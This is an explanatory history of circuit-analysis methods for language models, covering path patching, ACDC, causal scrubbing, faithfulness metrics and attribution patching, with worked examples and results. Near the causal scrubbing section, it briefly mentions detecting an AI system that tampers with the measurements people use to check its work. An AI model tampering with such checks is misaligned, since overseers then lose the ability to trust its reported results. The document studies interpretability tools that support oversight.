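A hypothesis about a circuit usually involves many paths together. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and two colleagues at Redwood extended the method to test any set of paths from input to output. A researcher specifies which paths are important and feeds all the others a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

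Paths that share components make this difficult, because changing a shared component changes every path through it. The solution is to copy the shared parts until each path has its own input. Suppose a network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path, so the researchers give each appearance its own label:

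output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

For an invented example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square it. With x = 1, the output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12, and with x = 0 it is 0. A researcher who thinks that f₁ ignores the output of f₀ sets x₃ to 0 and leaves the other three at 1. The output becomes 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, a discrepancy of 8. Redwood's score compares this with the effect of changing every path:

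proportion explained = 1 − (average discrepancy / average effect of changing all paths) = 1 − 8/12 = 33%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues pointed out that errors in opposite directions can cancel in the faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit, because the score compares two averages. The discrepancy avoids this problem because it is an absolute value for each input.

The researchers first applied the method to induction, the copying of repeated text, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021 as the work of two cooperating attention heads. In a two-layer model with no MLPs, the paths in that simple account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads on the model's prediction error. They raised this figure in stages.

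- Letting the induction heads receive information about the relevant tokens through any first-layer head brought it to 48.6%.
- Allowing matches on up to three recent tokens, instead of one, brought it to 55.2%.
- One of the two heads also turned out to favour words that had appeared anywhere earlier in the text, whether or not the pattern repeated. Adding the paths for this habit brought the figure to 73.5%.

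The simple account described a real mechanism but did not explain most of what these heads did. Path patching could measure how much the account left unexplained and show which words it failed on.

A second experiment compared path patching with the noise used in causal tracing. GPT-2 Small continues "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number about 88% of the time. Adding noise to the number in the input to one layer 5 head lowered this to 82.5%, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. The head apparently helps the model recognise that a number is present, whatever its value. Only substitution excludes this head, as a researcher looking for heads that use the number's value would want.

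A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that includes only a bare majority of them fully explains the behaviour, even though it omits the rest. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 XL. They describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, a test that Redwood had published the year before.

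### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit by hand took many rounds of patching and interpretation. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, was by then an independent researcher. His co-authors were at University College London, the University of Cambridge and the nonprofit FAR AI. Redwood supported the project through its REMIX programme, and some of the authors did part of the work there.

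ACDC begins with the model's full graph of components (nodes) and connections (edges) and works back from the output, testing the edges into each node one at a time. To test an edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. The rule for deleting an edge is:

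delete if (divergence without the edge) − (divergence with it) < τ

Edges that fail this test stay in the graph, and deleted edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less well. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC kept 258 of 1,377 edges at τ = 0.005, and the divergence was 0.33. At τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold, because many small increases had added up.

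Each edge needs its own forward pass, and the detailed graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges. The original path patching needs more computation, with four passes per connection. With a coarser graph and 50 example sentences, a search for the indirect-object circuit took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Later in 2023, Conmy and two other researchers replaced the separate passes with a gradient estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

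### How much ACDC recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One of these completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier researchers had also found. These edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. For the indirect-object task, a run at threshold τ = 0.0575 returned nine attention heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine were among the 26 heads in the manual circuit, but ACDC missed the other 17.

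The researchers compared methods across all thresholds using a score on which 1 means perfect separation of circuit edges from other edges and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve. The table gives the scores for ACDC under two measures of the model's behaviour, and for two older methods adapted to the same task. Subnetwork probing uses training to learn which components to keep, and head importance scoring uses gradients to rank them.

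| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task's own measure | Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | Head importance, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.789 |

ACDC performed best on all three tasks when it used KL divergence, but on two of them it did only about as well as guessing when it used the task's own measure, such as the logit difference. On two tiny models that the researchers had built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts. Researchers studying an unknown circuit can't check which settings work in this way, because they have no correct circuit for comparison.

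ACDC also tends to miss components that push the model away from the right answer. Removing a negative name mover head raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep that difference high deletes the head. When ACDC used logit difference, it found none of these heads at any threshold. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, in a graph of 443 edges that also contained many heads absent from the manual circuit.

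Those extra heads may not all be errors, because the manually identified circuit used for comparison is uncertain. Wang and colleagues had described connections between groups of heads, and Conmy's team turned this into a list of 1,041 edges by joining every head in one group to every head in the next. Some of those edges probably do nothing, and the manual study may have missed others. In the Python documentation model, ACDC included a head that the original researchers had left out of their first circuit and later added.

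### From GPT-2 to the laboratories

The indirect-object circuit became a standard teaching example. Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with Wang, Variengien and Conmy, and the introductory tutorial for TransformerLens, his interpretability library, uses the same task. Other researchers looked for the circuit in different kinds of model, as in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). The circuit is now too well known to be a good test of whether an AI system can discover circuits by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts but credits the work to Anthropic.

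University researchers have continued to develop path-based methods. In *IPE* (2025), Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues noted that a change to one connection still spreads from the receiver through every later route. Their method, from the Politecnico di Milano, follows a change along a single chain from input to output and keeps it out of all other routes. It recovered 97.5% of the components in the indirect-object circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. On a public benchmark, its GPT-2 circuits matched the model about as closely as those from the best competing method, with a distance of 0.02 (lower is better). On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers, its distance was 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best method, probably because the search covered too few of the possible paths.

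The people who created path patching mostly stayed outside the AI laboratories. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a course page from David Bau's research group, lists where the indirect-object paper's five authors were in October 2024. Wang was a first-year student at Harvard, Variengien was at the French organisation EffiSciences, Shlegeris was at Redwood and Steinhardt was at the University of California, Berkeley. Only Conmy had joined an AI laboratory, as a research engineer at Google DeepMind. Callum McDougall, who led a 2023 study of a negative head in GPT-2 Small with Conmy as a co-author, later worked on Anthropic's circuit research.

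That research appeared in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which lists path patching (misprinted as "patch patching") among the most common techniques for analysing circuits by hand. The researchers objected that such techniques generally do not give connections an interpretable strength, and that automated versions need a forward pass for every step. Their own method approximates the model's MLPs with a separately trained network of more readable features and holds the attention patterns fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then the product of an activation and a weight, which they can calculate without patching each connection. They checked the resulting graphs by strengthening or suppressing features and observing the effects. This is a causal intervention, but it does not send a value from another prompt down a chosen connection, so Anthropic receives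 only a "cited" grade for path patching on the basis of this paper.

Conmy's appointment shows that Google DeepMind employed an expert in the method, which is weaker evidence of its use there than an experiment would be. In 2023, the company's researchers had studied how its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Yao and Prakash, the study selected the important heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head's output raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. Like the first round of path patching on GPT-2, this identifies the heads that act directly on the output, but it requires no patching. It does not show which earlier heads those heads depend on, which the later rounds of path patching were designed to find.

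## Causal scrubbing and later tests of circuit explanations, 2022–2026

Path patching shows which connections in a model carry information, but not what the information is, so a researcher can correctly show that one attention head depends on another and still be wrong about what the second head computes. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test for both kinds of claim. The researcher writes down a complete explanation of a behaviour, replaces every activation that could change without affecting the behaviour if the explanation were right, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

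In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues objected that researchers were inventing new checks for each study. For example, Meng's team had supported its account of factual memory by editing facts in a model, while Anthropic's paper on induction heads offered six lines of evidence. Chan and his co-authors wanted a method closer to automatic software testing, which would give the same kind of verdict on any explanation. They credited the influence of Wang, Conmy and Variengien's indirect-object work and of unpublished research on "heuristic explanations" at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

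### The test on a four-node graph

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: a graph of the model's real computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and a mapping from each node of the simple graph to one in the real graph. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D combines their results. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. C and the third number supposedly don't matter.

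Two inputs are equivalent at a node if the simple graph gives them the same value there. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent at A because 5 and 8 are both above 3. They are also equivalent at D, but not at B, where 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. If the hypothesis is right, swapping a node's activation between equivalent inputs should not hurt the model's performance, and neither should replacing an unimportant activation with its value on any input.

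The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. In this run, the first two inputs come from the draft and the rest are invented.

1. Choose a reference input, (5, 6, 7), and keep its label as the correct answer.
2. For D, pick a random input that is equivalent to the reference at D, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input equivalent to (8, 0, 4) at A, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one equivalent to (8, 0, 4) at B, such as (2, 3, 6). For C, pick any input, such as (1, 9, 2).
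4. A supposedly uses only the first number, so keep the 4 and take A's other two numbers from another random input. A might then receive (4, 7, 7). B keeps only its second number, 3, and might receive (6, 3, 5).
5. Compute A, B and C on these inputs, let D combine the results, and compare the prediction with the label of the reference input.

The procedure is recursive because each choice constrains only the choices directly behind it. B's input has to match (8, 0, 4), not the reference, so B now receives a 3 where the reference had a 6. Under the hypothesis this is harmless, because A still receives a number above 3 and the answer is still "true". Almost nothing of the original input remains in the run except the facts the hypothesis treats as important.

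Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions that is lower for better models. They then place the result on a scale:

share of loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The usual baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs, so that the labels have no relation to the model's outputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model performs as well as the original. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

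Suppose the model works exactly as described, each number is equally likely to be above 3 or not, and the loss is the error rate. The original model makes no errors. The label is "true" three times out of four, so shuffling the labels produces errors 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5% of the time. If a researcher wrongly proposes that only A matters, scrubbing gives B random inputs. The model then errs when the first number is not above 3 (half the time) and B's new input falls on the opposite side of 3 from the original (half of those cases). The error rate is 25%, and the share recovered is (37.5 − 25) / 37.5, or 33%.

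### Induction heads

Redwood tried the method on the standard account of induction heads, in which a first-layer head records which token came before each position and the induction head uses that record to continue repeated text. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of this account on a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs.

The researchers found two induction heads by inspecting attention patterns. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help, and scores were lower when all tokens were included. As a baseline, they ran the two heads on a different text instead of shuffling labels, the usual method. The different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the share of this 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovered.

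In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token's initial vector, and its keys come only from the head that attends to the previous token. The researchers scrubbed each of these three inputs separately and then all three at once.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on the relevant tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
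| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads, for queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rough rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The fourth hypothesis has the highest score but explains less than the last two, because it allows four heads to do whatever they normally do. Three of them often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same vector as the current token, so attending to it produces the same output as attending to the current position. The fifth hypothesis uses this fact and scores only five points lower. The last one adds cases such as "I've", where the previous-token head skips the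 apostrophe.

The table also shows why testing an explanation's claims separately can make it look more accurate than it is. In every row, the joint score is within about 1.5 points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the separate scores of 51%, 79% and 90% multiply to 36%, and the three claims together recovered 35% of the performance. Redwood's 2023 path patching study later found a similar shortfall.

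Before revealing the result, the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who had worked on Anthropic's induction-heads paper and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently expected the simple account to do badly.

### Balanced brackets

The second experiment used a three-layer transformer trained to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, although it has two brackets of each kind. The Redwood team had already studied this model by other means and believed that it used two tests. The count test checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The horizon test checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from right to left. The string "())(" fails the horizon test at its last bracket, which is the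 first one read.

The first hypothesis assigned the count test to two attention heads and the horizon test to a third. To test it, the team replaced the first two heads' outputs with outputs from strings that gave the same count-test result, and the third head's output with one from a string that gave the same horizon-test result. They took the rest of the model's direct contributions from a run on a random string. The table gives the main results, each averaged over 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

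| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Two heads do the count test, one does the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds where the two count heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead splits the horizon head's input by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
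| Corrects that version for uneven attention in the first layer | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Combines the detailed accounts of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Correcting a claim raised the score, as in the step from 88% to 93%. Adding detail usually lowered it, because every extra claim allows more replacements. The team would not have known from the first score alone that a correction was needed, because the count test was only slightly wrong and agrees with the corrected test on most strings.

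These percentages look better than they should. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57, or about 87% on Redwood's scale. The combined explanation, with a loss of 1.22, does worse than this constant guess. After publication, a member of the team acknowledged the problem and said the original post should have included the comparison, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. The researcher reasoned that scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and that a simple rescaling of the outputs would probably beat the constant guess. Another commenter replied that outsiders had little reason to care about such a number without much more justification.

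The score also depends on how independently the inputs are sampled. The horizon head flags a string if any position looks wrong. When the hypothesis split its input by position, the algorithm could draw up to 40 separate strings for one run, and one wrongly flagged position was enough to make the answer wrong. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. In two further experiments, the team made this hypothesis more specific, and the score rose from 77% to 84% in one and 81% in the other, for reasons the researchers considered unjustified. They concluded that even a hypothesis with a good score should be checked adversarially, by someone trying to find a flaw in it.

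A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. For the much lower scores in these experiments, they could not say whether the explanations were useful or so incomplete as to be worthless.

### Comparison with interchange intervention accuracy

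Causal scrubbing closely resembles the interchange interventions that Geiger and colleagues had developed at Stanford. The Redwood and Stanford groups seem to have reached the idea mostly independently. The related-work discussion in the Redwood draft covers ablation, causal tracing and heuristic explanations, but not the Stanford papers. A commenter later suggested that the overlap might be a case of AI safety researchers rediscovering academic work.

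The Stanford test changes the simple graph alongside the network and compares their answers. Causal scrubbing uses the graph only to decide which swaps to allow. It allows only swaps that leave every value in the graph unchanged, so the network's performance should stay the same too.

Causal scrubbing also splits the network into separate paths, a step that Redwood's 2023 path patching paper reused. Suppose that A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed D. Three routes then lead from A to D: through B, through C, and through B and then C. If a researcher replaces the activations of B and C in the ordinary graph, D no longer depends on the original input. If each route has its own input instead, D can respond to a mixture of three inputs that no intervention on the original graph could produce. Researchers can therefore test a claim that an early head matters to one later head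 and not to another. However, the computing time for one run can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Early versions of the Stanford test changed only one variable at a time, so they accepted the following wrong explanation. A network has five identical units, each of which outputs "true" if a number is between 5 and 10, and the network reports the majority answer. The proposed algorithm also has five units, but two check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The algorithm answers "true" if at least four of its units do.

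The network and the wrong algorithm give the same answer after any single swap, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. With a base input of 7, all five units in both start as "true", so at least four remain "true" after one swap and both still answer "true". With a base input of 3, the network has no "true" units and the algorithm has two, and one more changes neither answer. Swapping two units at once exposes the error. If the base input is 3 and the two units that supposedly check for "at least 5" take their values from a run on 7, the algorithm has four "true" units and answers "true", while the network has only two and answers "false". Later versions of the test allow several swaps at once and reject this explanation.

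Causal scrubbing also rejects this explanation. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the reference is 7, a unit that supposedly checks for "at least 5" can equally well receive 18, which is also at least 5. The real unit then outputs "false". Four of the five units become unreliable in this way, and the network gives the right answer for 7 only 11 times out of 16.

In the reverse case, every node in the explanation passes on the whole input. This explanation doesn't describe how the model works, but it treats all information at every node as important, so causal scrubbing replaces nothing and the explanation gets a perfect score. The Stanford test can detect the mismatch because its swaps change the values in the explanation.

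Both tests use only the final output, so neither can detect an invented step that has no influence on it. They can also reject a good explanation. If a network simulates a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, an explanation that is almost exact at every step will still produce a completely different result after enough steps, and will fail both tests.

### Errors that cancel

A more practical weakness of causal scrubbing comes from averaging the loss. With Redwood's support, researchers built small programs whose workings they knew and used the method to test true and false explanations of them. The method performed well on a program that adds four digits. When the researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the digits, hypotheses that got more intermediate sums wrong received worse scores.

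They then found a false explanation that scored 100%. It concerns a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1, but gives an answer that is always 2 too high. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number, which lets causal scrubbing replace that number at random.

| Last number in the list | Replacement | How often | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
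| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |

The average error is still 2, so the program appears to perform just as well without information about the last number. With shuffled labels the error is 6, and the share recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. But the replacement changed the output in half of the cases. This can happen only if the original model makes mistakes, as language models often do, because a perfect model has no errors for a replacement to reduce by chance.

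Checking each input separately would reveal the problem, and Redwood's researchers said they had begun to do so. In their 2023 path patching paper, they score each input separately.

A second limitation, which is harder to remove, is that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish explanations that describe the same relation between input and output. If a researcher claims only that part of a network sorts a list, a perfect score does not show which sorting algorithm that part uses. Breaking the explanation into smaller steps narrows the possibilities but usually lowers the score, as the bracket experiment showed.

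### Why few researchers used it

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, still considered its score the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. But he described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. He was glad Redwood had left and wished it had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

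He gives three reasons in his review for the lack of follow-up. The method is moderately annoying to implement. It makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are, so researchers have little incentive to use it. And researchers in the field put little effort into checking whether their explanations are faithful. Redwood had also used the method on the indirect-object circuit, with results he called mediocre.

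The published posts support his first reason. The bracket experiment relied on Redwood's own software library. The team had not yet released the code and warned that outsiders would need a lot of time to understand it. The group that tested the method on small programs received Redwood's implementation and teaching materials directly. Activation patching required much less help, since anyone could try it with Nanda's TransformerLens library and a tutorial.

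Shlegeris also guessed that a simpler method would not have worked. The aim was to score a whole explanation with one number, and he saw no way to do that without applying every intervention at once. The induction-head results support him, because none of the three separate scores would have shown how poorly the full explanation performed.

One researcher replied to the review, agreeing with much of it but pointing out that some people had used the method. The researcher had checked explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic and combine elements of mathematical groups, and the arithmetic results held up well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. The reply also mentioned Erik Jenner's closely related research programme, which was still active. All the completed uses it described in detail involved toy or very small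 models, which is consistent with Shlegeris's claim that nobody had produced a highly faithful explanation of a larger one.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind ran the full causal scrubbing test on any model. Google DeepMind's grade is "cited" because its Hydra effect paper credits Redwood for resample ablation, the replacement step in causal scrubbing. That step was easy to adopt alone because it requires only another input and a saved activation. The full method also requires a researcher to commit to an explanation of what every important part of the model computes.

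Shlegeris recommended judging work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks instead. One of his examples was detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. A method that succeeds at this is valuable even if nobody can fully explain the model, although it may not work on other tasks.

### Faithfulness scores and the choice of replacement

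Researchers continued to report simpler faithfulness scores for their circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), by Miller and colleagues, shows that these scores depend on both the circuit and what the researcher substitutes for the rest of the model.

Redwood had explained part of the reason in 2022. Suppose a model normally relies on component M2 but learned during training to use M3 whenever M2 was switched off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so M2 appears unimportant. Replacing M2's value with its value from another input supplies plausible but wrong information without activating M3, so performance falls and M2 appears important.

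Replacing an activation with its average has a different problem. The average may be a value that the component never produces, and the rest of the model can respond to it arbitrarily. If the average happens to push predictions upwards, the ablation will improve performance on examples where the model usually guesses too low and reduce it where the model guesses too high. Neither change shows whether the component carries useful information.

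These differences affect well-known results. For example, the 87% score for the indirect-object circuit relied on replacing activations with averages, and in tests of ACDC on tiny models, replacing them with zeros worked far better than using corrupted values. Faithfulness scores from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same kind of replacement, on the same kinds of component, with similar inputs.

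### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Standardising the replacement would still not show whether a similar score could arise by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the usual analysis. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

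In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has similar false positives. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Several directions in its activations still correlated with whether the reviews were positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than expected because the activations retained enough information about the words.

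This demonstration concerns correlations and probes, whose weaknesses researchers already knew. For causal methods, the paper relies on other studies. Exhaustive searches of toy models, some by the same group, found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, and apparently good explanations even in random networks. The paper also cites a theoretical result that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. A researcher who intervenes on a network can therefore still make a false discovery by searching through enough possible explanations.

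Correcting for the number of tests, which solved the salmon problem, would be only a partial remedy. The sweep of individual heads described earlier for GPT-2 Small involves 2,016 patches, and if each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 100 would do so. But Méloux and colleagues see a deeper cause in a lack of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Writing θ for an explanation and P(θ) for the distribution of observations it implies, the condition is:

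if θ₁ ≠ θ₂, then P(θ₁) ≠ P(θ₂)

If a network has two redundant components that can each produce an answer alone, one researcher may find a circuit through the first and another a circuit through the second. Both circuits will reproduce the behaviour, so collecting more of the same data cannot show which explanation is right. Which circuit a researcher finds then depends on details such as the search algorithm or the prompts.

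The simplest safeguard is to apply the same method to the same architecture with random weights. In a hypothetical example, a search finds a circuit that reproduces 85% of a trained model's behaviour. The researcher repeats the search on 100 random networks and measures how much of each network's own behaviour the best circuit reproduces. If 30 of them reach 85%, the original score is weak evidence that the circuit reflects anything learned in training. If none do, chance is a much less likely explanation. When Méloux and his co-authors used such a test on probes, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They credit earlier work with anticipating the approach, including research on probes and a 2024 study of circuits by Shi and colleagues.

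Méloux and colleagues consider beating random networks a very low bar, since a circuit can beat every one of them and still be only one of many circuits that fit. They would treat an explanation as an estimate, report how much it varies with the data and the method, and compare it with serious alternatives. They would also require a useful explanation to predict the effects of new interventions. This is close to Shlegeris's view that explanations should be shown to work in practice. But Shlegeris took the poor scores as a reason to leave interpretability, while Méloux and colleagues see the failures as a reason to rebuild its methods on statistical inference.

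## Attribution patching, from Anthropic to universities and Google DeepMind, 2022–2024

Causal scrubbing made patching stricter but required more work and computing time. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda began developing at Anthropic in early 2022, is less exact but much faster, because it estimates the effects of all patches at once with only three passes through the model.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

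Activation patching measures the effect of a change by making the change and running the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when a number it depends on changes slightly. If raising a number by 0.01 raises the logit difference by 0.03, the gradient is 3.

Let m be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let a be one activation, which may contain many numbers. Close to the value that a takes on the corrupted prompt, a straight line approximates the metric:

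m(clean a) ≈ m(corrupted a) + (clean a − corrupted a) · gradient of m at corrupted a

The left side is the metric after a patch that copies the clean activation into the corrupted run. Subtracting the metric of the unpatched run leaves the attribution patching formula:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the metric on the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In an invented example, an activation is (1.0, 2.0) on the corrupted prompt and (1.5, 1.0) on the clean one, and the gradients are 3 and −0.5. The clean values differ from the corrupted ones by 0.5 and −1.0, so the estimate is 0.5 × 3 + (−1.0) × (−0.5) = 2.0. If the corrupted run had a logit difference of −3, the patch should raise it to about −1.

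The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt and save the gradient for each activation.
4. Apply the formula to every activation of interest.

A backward pass works from the output towards the input and finds all the gradients in one sweep. Developers use it in training to learn how each weight affects the model's error. In attribution patching, researchers keep the weights fixed and use the gradients for the activations instead.

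The estimates can also be added together. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token, so a researcher can examine a layer, a head, or a head at one token without running the model again. Scores for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because changing an earlier head may also change a later one.

### The saving on GPT-2 XL

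GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda therefore estimated that it needs 30,000 times less compute. Patching single neurons on the same prompt would take about 31 million patches by his formulas, while the compute for attribution patching would barely change.

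Nanda conceded that this comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching. A researcher could patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then examine only the important heads position by position. With 20 important heads, the total would be 3,200 passes, and the saving would shrink to a factor of 800.

He also recommended using the estimates to shortlist the highest-scoring activations, then checking those with real patches. Checking 100 of them would bring the total to about 104 forward passes, still less than a thousandth of the full sweep. With this check, overestimating an unimportant activation wastes only one forward pass, but underestimating an important one is more serious because it may keep that activation off the shortlist.

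### Where a straight line fails

The estimate can be far off for attention weights. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one score varies, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table compares the estimated change with the true change for the standard sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

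| Change in score | Slope at the start | Estimated change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 0.0003 | −0.003 | −0.500 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.250 | +2.000 | +0.500 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.197 | −0.197 | −0.231 |

At a score of 8, the head already gives the position almost all its attention, so a tiny change in the score makes almost no difference. The gradient there does not reflect the steep part of the curve further along, so the estimate is too small by a factor of nearly 200. Starting from 0 produces an overestimate, which a real patch would correct. The estimate therefore depends on which run supplies the gradient as well as on the size of the change.

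Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each component uses it, causes a different error. If a stream of two numbers changes from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the metric is the second number minus the first after rescaling to length 1, the metric rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2. At the starting point, the gradient is 0 for the first number, because rescaling cancels a small change to it, and 0.1 for the second. The estimated change is therefore only 0 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

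Nanda had expected attribution patching to predict the effects of patches to the residual stream near the end of the model almost perfectly, but found that layer normalisation made the predictions inaccurate. He proposed treating the rescaling factor as a constant. In the two-number example, this changes the gradients to −0.1 and 0.1 and gives the right answer, because the old and new streams have the same length. It would work less well if the patch changed the length a lot, or if the model used the rescaling as part of its computation.

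These problems matter less for small changes. Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most whole layers. They agreed badly for the residual stream and for the first MLP, which in this model works much like an extension of the word embeddings. The estimates still recovered the broad outline of the known circuit.

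Attribution patching misses activations that matter only in combination, as do single activation patches from a clean run to a corrupted one. Nanda argued more broadly that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. The sigmoid is a counterexample, since a real patch would show the full change. He did, however, list attention weights near 0 or 1 among the cases likely to cause problems.

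Backup heads can compensate when a name mover head is patched, so activation patching can understate the name mover's importance. Attribution patching may still give it a large score, because the gradient reflects only the start of the backup heads' adjustment. Nanda suggested that this error could help when searching for redundant parts of a circuit, even if the score has the wrong sign.

### Nanda's route from Anthropic to Google DeepMind

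Nanda first encountered activation patching in an academic paper on causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, which he says heavily inspired his project at Anthropic. Chris Olah, his colleague there, suggested trying gradient-based approximations. Nanda worked on the project at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and left it unfinished.

Nanda was no longer at Anthropic when he published the attribution patching post. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with him, described him as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field. The post came with a notebook that ran the method on GPT-2 Small using TransformerLens, so readers could repeat the experiments without access to Anthropic's models or software.

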